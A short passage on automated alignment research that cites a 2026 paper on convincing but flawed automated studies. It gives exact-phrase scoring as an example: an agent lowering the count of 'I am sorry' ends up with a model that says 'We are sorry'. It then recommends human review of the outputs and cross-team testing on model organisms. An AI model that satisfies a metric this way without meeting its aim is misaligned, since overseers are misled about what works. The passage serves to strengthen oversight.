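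Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research can look convincing and still contain serious errors that nobody notices, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Exact-phrase scoring is one such error. An agent trying to lower the count of "I am sorry" could, without cheating, arrive at a model that says "We are sorry" instead, and every run in the search would confirm the result. People should therefore read a sample of the winning model's triggered answers. Organisms from another team make the best final test, because those from a single team may share a weakness that the search has exploited.
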